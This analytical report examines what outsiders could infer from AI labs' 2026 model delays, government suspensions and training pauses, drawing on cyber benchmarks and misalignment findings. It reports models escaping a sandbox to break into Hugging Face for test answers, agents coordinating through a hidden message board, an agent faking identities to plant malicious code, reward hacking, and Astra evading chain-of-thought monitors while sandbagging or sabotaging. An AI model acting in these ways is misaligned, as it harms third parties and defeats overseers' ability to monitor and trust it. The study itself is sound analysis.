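Ten attempts are too few to read much into the difference between three successes and six. But Mythos Preview was the only model to finish Cooling Tower, and other tests also suggest it was more capable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Many of the tests on which the two models had looked equal were too easy to separate them.

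Here, unusually, we can estimate the difference between R, the private results, and R₀, what outsiders would have guessed. Someone who extended the public trend would have underestimated the model's hacking ability by about seven months of progress. That gap is large, given the Institute's February estimate that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, but it is far from a complete break with earlier progress.

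The evidence is much less clear on finding flaws than on exploiting them. Epoch AI's count of serious flaws disclosed by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. But the partners had suddenly received a great deal of free computing and a reason to look, so an older model with the same amount of computing might have found many of the same flaws.

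Two outside checks made Mythos Preview look less exceptional. The startup AISLE reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a known flaw may be much easier than searching for one, so this doesn't quite reproduce Anthropic's work. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview on code that other AI tools had already scanned. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was more impressed and rated the model as equal to elite security researchers, although the model found no new types of flaw.

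Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a big advance in writing exploits, and that it was better at finding flaws mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. Anthropic's announcement had claimed a leap in both. The charge of exaggeration is therefore partly justified for finding flaws, but not for exploits, which Cheng and colleagues said had worried the company most. They said this only in May, after the criticism had begun, but the system card had included the Firefox results from the start.

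### The public version in June

Anthropic said in April that it eventually wanted customers to be able to use models as capable as Mythos, and that it would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported on 28 May, as Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, that the company had made "swift progress" on safeguards. On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

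Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that this would also affect some legitimate scientific and security work. It released the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5 and with some safeguards removed, to a small group of approved organisations.

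The two releases are a better test of the rival explanations than anything available in April. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so they presumably need about the same computing power. A shortage of chips can't explain why Anthropic sold one to everyone and restricted the other. A shortage also gives a company no reason to annoy paying customers by sending some of their harmless requests to a weaker model. In October, Anthropic still required security professionals to apply for models with fewer safeguards.

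A computing shortage may still have affected the timing. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two-fifths of the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have learned to run such models more cheaply, or it may have had more chips by June. Either would have made a wide release easier, regardless of Anthropic's progress on safeguards.

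The marketing explanation is harder to test, because an exclusive version keeps its mystique after the public version comes out. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* raised the cynics' question of why Anthropic would release Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, but found the company's actions understandable on economic grounds. The safeguards are also a partial answer, if they work. The later models were suspended that same month at the government's request, so customers had little time to find out whether they did.

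## Releases held back at a government's request

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, three days after launching them, because the US government ordered it to restrict them. The company had already seen its test results when it released the models, so the withdrawal gave outsiders little reason to change their view of those results. It did suggest that the government had learned something, or thought it had.

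The decision equation still applies when a government decides, but the rule, the information and the other motives are then the government's. Officials may have seen the lab's results, but they may also be acting on their own tests, intelligence, a report from another company or a political dispute.

A made-up example shows how much this weakens the inference. Suppose a government holds back 60% of the models about which it has received a worrying outside report, and 5% of the rest. Suppose also that it receives such reports about 30% of models with alarming private results and 20% of other models, since outsiders find holes in the safeguards of fairly harmless models too. The government is then 12 times as likely to hold a model back if it has received a report. But it is only about 1.3 times as likely to do so if the private results are alarming (21.5% compared with 16%). Someone who thought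 there was a 20% chance that the lab's results were alarming would raise that estimate to about 25% on learning that the government had held the model back.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to bar every foreign national from using either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

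The worldwide shutdown was therefore partly a side effect of the legal tool the government used, and outsiders would have been wrong to judge the seriousness of the problem from the scale of the shutdown. The government had no obvious alternative. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) pointed out that an executive order on AI security, signed ten days earlier, gave the government no way to stop a release.

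Anthropic announced the order the same day, so readers knew at once whose decision it was. They knew much less about the reason. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the White House did not immediately respond to the Financial Times's request for comment, according to the newspaper's first report, carried by The Irish Times (2026). Anthropic said it understood that the government had heard of a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

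Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 June. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If this is right, the Amazon report revealed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards but no dangerous ability that other models lacked.

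Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the report down. But it also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Misrepresenting the department that had just restricted its models would have been risky. The repair was also modest. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter, that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. A filter built in under three weeks would probably not have satisfied officials who thought the model itself was too dangerous to sell.

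Politics may have played a part too. Anthropic was suing the government because the Pentagon had called it a supply-chain risk, and President Trump had said that "left-wing nut jobs" ran the company. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

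By then Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list included earlier government access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Officials might have wanted most of these commitments regardless of what Amazon had found, so the agreement doesn't show how worried they were about the jailbreak.

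### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case became public through a leak on 25 June, when The Information reported that Sam Altman had told staff the company would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to. Altman wrote in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, and he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

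Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it was now doing the same with all models of that calibre.

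OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), whose title names the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models. It said it was starting with a limited preview "at their request" and did not think such a process should become the long-term default. But OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a phased release, saying that benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model and that the model's abilities had improved sharply. A reader could attribute the limited release to either the government or the company. Both explanations may be true, since OpenAI could have planned a gradual release that the government then made narrower. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how long it would have waited without the request.

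OpenAI published some of its test results with the announcement, so outsiders didn't have to infer much about the model from the delay. GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is built, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as many output tokens.

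The government's request was still better evidence about the model than the order against Fable 5 had been, because OpenAI had shown officials what GPT-5.6 could do before they asked for the limits. Their request therefore partly reflected the company's own results. An outsider who knew only of the request could reasonably have guessed that the model was about as good at hacking as Mythos. But if officials were making the same request for every model at that level, it would not have justified guessing that OpenAI had found something worse.

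CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wide release. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

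The official was right about the law, since OpenAI was complying with a request and Anthropic with an order. But OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse when its main rival had just lost its two best models. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the preview, the think tank FAI argued that the two cases amounted to a system of compulsory approval. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* did not distinguish between the request and the order. It described the administration as having halted both companies' releases, and called the publicity a coup for the AI industry. A lab can benefit from that publicity even if it opposed the delay.

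### A review that outsiders cannot see

Meanwhile, the administration was turning these improvised talks into a regular process. An order President Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to select those partners. The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing.

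The White House finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Even the threshold for a covered model is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Sources described some of the contents to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. While the government reviews a model, the company has to limit its employees' access to it, store it in a high-security environment and log in detail who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, so outsiders may not know which agency is delaying a model.

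Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organisations on the left and right jointly asked for the framework's release. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers.

This makes later delays harder to interpret. If a lab does its own extra safety work while the government reviews the model, the launch has to wait for whichever takes longer:

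observed delay = the larger of (lab's own delay, government review)

If the review takes 30 days and the model comes out 30 days late, the lab may have wanted no delay, or it may have wanted 29 days because its tests had gone badly. Only a delay longer than the review shows that the lab needed more time, and outsiders can't recognize such a delay unless they know that a review took place and when it ended.

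The limits on staff access are similarly hard to interpret. A lab gives up valuable work when it stops its own researchers from using a new model, so outsiders could normally treat that as evidence of concern. Under the framework, the lab may just be following the rules of the review. Axios also reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so any delay is likely to come when customers are already expecting a launch.

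A confirmed review suggests that the government considers the model a national security risk. If the NSA has formally designated the model, that suggests it did well on the classified hacking tests. Outsiders can infer little from either about whether the model behaves badly or whether its safeguards work, because both are evidence about its abilities.

Companies and officials can reduce the confusion by saying who made a decision. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release. That made it unlikely that the government had asked for the delay.

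### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a limited group of approved organisations. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute beforehand, although comparable US organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time the institute had missed testing a major model before launch.

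British officials feared a wider protectionist shift in which American AI companies would fall into line with the Trump administration. But a Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic gave no public explanation.

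Another possible reason was that the institute's earlier findings had embarrassed the company. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, and that Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of these. In one case, an agent invented identities to persuade a maintainer of a genuine open-source project to accept malicious code. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) mentioned both the findings and the decision to withhold the model, but the article noted that Anthropic had not linked them.

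If Anthropic was avoiding another bad report, it presumably expected Mythos 5.1 to do badly, and outsiders should have become more worried. If it was following Washington's wishes, it would have done the same with a perfectly safe model.

Most of the evidence suggests that Anthropic was following Washington's wishes. A company trying to hide bad results would have had little reason to let American testers see the model. Anthropic had also published an assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, which is still high but down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. However, Ticong points out that the British institute tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also limited that model to selected US organisations after a government review. The administration finished its secret framework between the two releases, which might explain the change. Conner lists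 as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The Next Web suggested waiting for the next launch to see whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. On 25 September, Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the administration wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, with the reason given as "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

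These reports came more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 launched, so they don't prove that the White House was behind the earlier decision. But a request that covers two rival companies because of their nationality has nothing to do with how any one model performed in its tests. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites newspaper reports that the White House had reversed its block on British testing by 11 October.

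## OpenAI slows work on Astra

OpenAI disclosed on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The main cause was probably a break-in, publicly known since July, by OpenAI models other than Astra. Many people assumed the cause was Astra's hacking ability, which OpenAI had warned about on 7 August, but the pause began before that warning.

### What happened and when outsiders heard

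In July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could hack. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

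In mid-July, Hugging Face reported an intrusion by an AI agent. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its models were responsible, and a week later it said that no model it planned to release soon had taken part. That excluded Astra, and on 7 August OpenAI confirmed explicitly that Astra had not been involved.

| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July | 21 July |
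| Two-week pause in some training, including some of Astra's | After the break-in, starting by 4 August | 18 August |
| OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra | Night of 6 August | 7 August |
| Largest planned training run on hold | By 18 August | 18 August |
| Largest run restarts | 28 August | 1 September |
| OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | By 1 September | 1 September |
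| OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 3 September |

OpenAI did not give exact dates for the two-week pause. The pause had ended by 18 August, so it must have started by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. It probably started in July.

Outsiders heard about the two events in the opposite order. They learned about Astra's hacking ability on 7 August and about the training pause 11 days later, so it was natural to think that the hacking ability had led to the pause. An earlier clue came from Black Hat, a security conference held the week of 7 August, where OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios.

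### Two causes that the coverage merged

*OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) presented the training pause as a reaction to the hacking ability of OpenAI's newest models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* also attributed OpenAI's new safety practices to what the company had found in Astra. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) correctly said that the pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, but it also reported on 18 August that OpenAI had already determined that Astra was Critical, when OpenAI had said only that it might be.

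OpenAI was partly to blame for the confusion. In its 18 August announcement, it cited the break-in and, "separately", the evidence about Astra, then described all its new precautions as a response to both. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI was much clearer on 1 September, when it wrote that it had paused certain training after the incident to make its training systems more secure. A spokesperson said the same day that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*).

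The pause therefore resembles the Fed's response to news, which Bauer and Swanson documented. Outsiders who already knew about the break-in could expect OpenAI to stop and repair its systems, so they should have learned very little about Astra from the pause.

The resemblance is imperfect because OpenAI had the full records of the break-in and outsiders had only a summary. Outsiders could therefore infer something from the pause about how serious the break-in was. By early August they also had other evidence, because OpenAI staff had said at Black Hat that the agents had been cooperating for months through a message board that employees didn't know about. Outsiders also learned from the pause how OpenAI responds to a serious incident, which they had no good way of knowing before. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never paused part of its AI development over safety until then.

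The 7 August statement, by contrast, concerned a model that was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI said it based the statement on internal tests from "the past few days" and on expert assessments. Outsiders could have guessed that OpenAI's next model would be better at hacking than Sol, but they could not have concluded from public results that it might be Critical.

OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out Critical ability should have told outsiders much more about Astra than the pause in training did. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that after a break-in like July's, OpenAI would pause training 90% of the time if Astra was Critical, 80% if it was close to Critical and 70% if it was well below. Suppose also that OpenAI would say it could not rule out Critical ability 90% of the time if Astra was Critical, 30% if it was close and 2% if it was well below.

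| Astra's real hacking ability | Before either disclosure | After hearing only about the pause | After hearing only the 7 August statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10% | 12% | 47% |
| Close to Critical | 30% | 32% | 47% |
| Well below Critical | 60% | 56% | 6% |

The pause hardly changes the probabilities. The statement makes it very unlikely that Astra is well below the threshold, but doesn't show whether Astra is above it or slightly below. The difference between the two columns matters more than the exact figures, and comes from how likely OpenAI was to pause whatever its tests showed.

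OpenAI was probably not exaggerating for publicity, since it said it would let government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra's abilities.

### Very strong hacking ability

The most common explanation for the slowdown was OpenAI's own, that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, told reporters on 18 August that Astra was a sign new models would "do quite unprecedented things in the real world".

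OpenAI published some evidence for this on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws. That score could have been misleading if Astra's training data included those flaws, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. OpenAI reported that Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, with far fewer output tokens. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led tests, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

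Those were OpenAI's own results. Irregular, an outside evaluator, compared the two models in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. FrontierCyber, the first test in the table, uses real software and hardware. CyScenarioBench measures whether a model can carry out a whole attack and recover from mistakes.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
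| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Astra was clearly better, but it solved none of the Elite challenges and failed most of the Hard ones. It did better on Hard than on Medium, so the difficulty labels are probably only a rough guide. These results don't contradict the Critical designation, because the framework's test is whether a model can break into many hardened systems, not all of them. They are evidence against reading "Critical" to mean that no system was safe from Astra.

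The UK's AI Security Institute published the most convincing outside evidence on 1 December. It had tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. Unlike the network in The Last Ones, the simulation that Mythos Preview had finished in April, Zero Energy was well secured, and the institute had not deliberately left a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the details.

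| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The row for GPT-6 Astra is the one relevant to what people inferred in August, though the headlines were mostly about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. The institute said its results supported OpenAI's view that both models were Critical. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

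The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start, though Sol's failures suggest that the network still posed some difficulty. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. That matters for judging the danger to the public, but much less for inferring OpenAI's private results, because OpenAI's framework also rates models without most of their usual refusals.

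People who inferred in August that Astra was exceptionally good at hacking were therefore right. Given what they knew, it was also reasonable for others to conclude only that OpenAI could not rule this out, because a company might say "cannot rule out" about a model that later turns out to be harmless. OpenAI took 25 days to go from that wording to a firm designation for Astra.

### Signs of misalignment

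Others thought OpenAI had slowed down because its models were misaligned. The main evidence was Sam Altman's statement on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt that "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios took this as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment.

Altman's remarks are good evidence that OpenAI had found misalignment in some of its models, but much weaker evidence about Astra. The post described a general policy, and when Altman told the journalist Alex Heath about "various degrees of misalignment", he was referring to OpenAI's unreleased models, in the plural. Those presumably included the research prototype that had helped break into Hugging Face. Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development was caused*, a summary of Heath's article in TIME, attributes the decision to a collection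 of research observations.

The commentator thezvi claimed more broadly that OpenAI was slowing down "perhaps mainly" because its models were misaligned. The claim rested partly on OpenAI's announcement that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Thezvi guessed that OpenAI was relying more heavily on reinforcement learning for long tasks and for agents that work together, and that this was producing misalignment the company could no longer ignore.

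Thezvi also distinguished between the pauses. The two-week pause was over. Much of the work on Astra was waiting for more secure computer systems, which is mostly a security matter. But OpenAI was also holding back its largest training run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". On 1 September, it explained that this run was for future versions of Astra. The delay to that run fits the misalignment reading best. Altman had said that the slowdown would affect later releases more than the next ones.

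OpenAI's later tests mostly suggest that Astra itself was not unusually misaligned. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation its models were working on when they broke into Hugging Face, and added forbidden targets as bait. A model could work on its task honestly or attack the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and still solved some of the tasks.

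In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked one of its actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which came out with the model and summarises its system card, reports a much larger comparison. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

However, these results describe Astra in September, after OpenAI had strengthened its alignment training. If Astra was misaligned in July, OpenAI might have fixed the problem before publishing any results, and the published result would still be zero.

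The Safety overview also reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, the monitors didn't catch it. When told to carry out sabotage, Astra could sometimes do so without setting them off. Because Astra was following instructions, these results show that it can evade the monitors, not that it would choose to, but they still make good behaviour harder to verify. The 56% and zero figures are less affected because they count what the models did, though a model that recognised the bait would also leave it alone.

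On 28 September, the AI Security Institute published a less favourable finding, listed in its *Updates on AISI's work*. In its simulations, Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two sets of tests don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI designed its bait test around the failure that had just embarrassed it, and said it had concentrated on teaching Astra to respect security restrictions. A model can learn not to repeat one kind of mistake and still make another. OpenAI also added a note to the system card on 22 September saying that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and it gave Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix (OpenAI, 2026).

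In August, outsiders therefore had too little evidence to conclude that Astra in particular was misaligned, and the later evidence is mixed. The later evidence much more strongly supports the broader conclusion that OpenAI was worried about alignment across its models. In an interview that Axios (2026) published on the day of Astra's release, Altman predicted that "from here on" progress on alignment and safety would set the company's pace.

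### Cover for financial trouble

Some people online suggested that the pause was an excuse for being behind. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and press reports said that its revenue growth had lagged behind Anthropic's in the second quarter while its losses deepened. They argued that investors might forgive a company that was behind because it was being careful, since it could speed up again, but not one that was simply doing badly. At least one person who explained this theory said they weren't claiming it was true.

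Altman gave the theory some support by admitting to real problems. ThePrint quotes a TIME interview in which Altman said OpenAI had made "missteps" in product direction and "fell behind where we wanted to be" in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. OpenAI might therefore have wanted an excuse. But a company using a pause as an excuse would be unlikely to admit the underlying problem in a magazine interview.

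The timing doesn't fit the theory very well either. OpenAI disclosed the training pause only after it ended, although it would have been most useful as an excuse while it was happening. The pause also couldn't explain weak results from a quarter that had ended before it began. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after disclosing the pause, in the month that, according to thezvi, prediction markets had forecast. A spokesperson said the release had slipped by some weeks, but that delay was too short to excuse much.

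The later hacking results also count against the theory, because they show that OpenAI faced a real danger. They don't rule out that some executives also found the slowdown convenient.

Other observers offered a commercial explanation that didn't involve deception. In *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, Albergotti (2026) argued that "safety is the product" and that OpenAI would not last long if its models were unreliable. Joshua Saxe, whom thezvi quotes, called the company "a rational microeconomic actor pursuing its self interest". Saxe thought nobody wants to train models that regularly hack their way out of their containers and expose the company to lawsuits.

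This explanation fits the evidence well. It is less flattering to OpenAI, but it makes the slowdown more informative about the company's models. A lab that cares mainly about profit will pause only if it thinks it would lose more by carrying on, so its pause suggests a serious problem, whereas a lab that cares a great deal about safety might pause over a slight suspicion. Outsiders already knew about one serious problem from the Hugging Face break-in. The pause was good evidence that OpenAI took the break-in seriously, but it wasn't evidence about Astra's tests.

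### A safety framework under revision

All these decisions were harder to interpret because OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time, and the safeguards were changing from week to week. But OpenAI's definition of Critical was essentially the same on 7 August and 1 September, so outsiders could still learn something definite about Astra from the label.

OpenAI's published framework requires safeguards during development for Critical models. In August, OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that used tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was only classified as High. Someone who saw OpenAI monitoring Sol during development and relied on the published rule would have wrongly concluded that Sol was Critical.

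The precautions that OpenAI took only for Astra were more informative. After concluding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI began monitoring every use of the model with tools, not just training and evaluations. Outsiders can infer more about a model's test results from the precautions a lab adds for that model than from the full list, which includes precautions it takes for all its recent models.

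The hold on the largest training run is even harder to interpret with the published framework, because the framework's thresholds are based on what a model can do, and OpenAI was waiting for evidence about how its models behave. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the 2025 version put risks such as bypassing safety mechanisms into "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing tests. On 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Until it published one, outsiders couldn't say how much evidence of alignment OpenAI needed to restart the run, so they could learn little from the length of the hold. When the run restarted on 28 August, OpenAI said only that the new safety and security requirements were in place.

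It was also unclear who was applying the framework. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Thezvi thought the report was greatly exaggerated, but also cited a Wired article reporting that the head of preparedness had left that role, which four people had held in three years. Because the framework relies on holistic judgment, new people could reach a different decision from the same test results, even if its text stayed the same.

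OpenAI could still release a model it had rated Critical, which some outsiders had not expected. Forlini described the framework as committing OpenAI to pause development when a model reached that level, to give it time to work out safeguards. OpenAI did pause a good deal of its work on Astra. But it released the model two days after formally designating it Critical, because it judged the safeguards sufficient, and limited only the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. In November it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at launch.

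That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described isolated test environments, alignment testing and close monitoring as normal parts of developing a model. These measures were news in August, when OpenAI was rushing to introduce or expand them, but outsiders can infer little about any particular model from routine steps.

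## Anthropic's unannounced pauses

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI appeared to be slowing down while Anthropic carried on. On 18 August, when OpenAI disclosed its two-week training pause, Axios reported that the two companies were "publicly diverging on how to manage safety risks". Four days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. Axios understood Anthropic to mean that its most capable models didn't need a pause as long as the company followed the safeguards in that report.

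In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the analyst ChrisGPT said that not committing to a pause "would most likely propel them to reach AGI first". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

But Anthropic had paused some of its training too, as it disclosed on 31 August. Outsiders had treated the lack of an announcement as evidence that there was no pause, but that evidence was weak.

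### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three interruptions to its reinforcement learning. All three involved training environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards.

| What Anthropic did | When | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview | February | The model was finding ways to cheat |
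| Froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Starting in April | It was adding environments faster than it could check them |
| Paused higher-risk environments for unreleased models for several weeks | After the July incidents | It needed time to build better monitoring |

In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model that predated these habits, changed the environments and resumed training.

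By spring, Anthropic's checks could not keep up with the number of new environments. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought, which might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic froze changes to its environments, but it didn't say that it had stopped training. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after fixing them. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

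If outsiders had known about these interruptions at the time, they would have learned the most about private results from the shortest one. Anthropic rolled back the February training because of behaviour that only its own staff had seen. But the delay was only three days, too short for anyone to notice in a launch date. The April freeze was evidence about Anthropic's training system more than about any one model. The pause after July, like OpenAI's, was partly a response to news.

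### The July incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside evaluator's test environment had mistakenly been left open to the internet. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a separate test, in which the institute had deliberately provided internet access.

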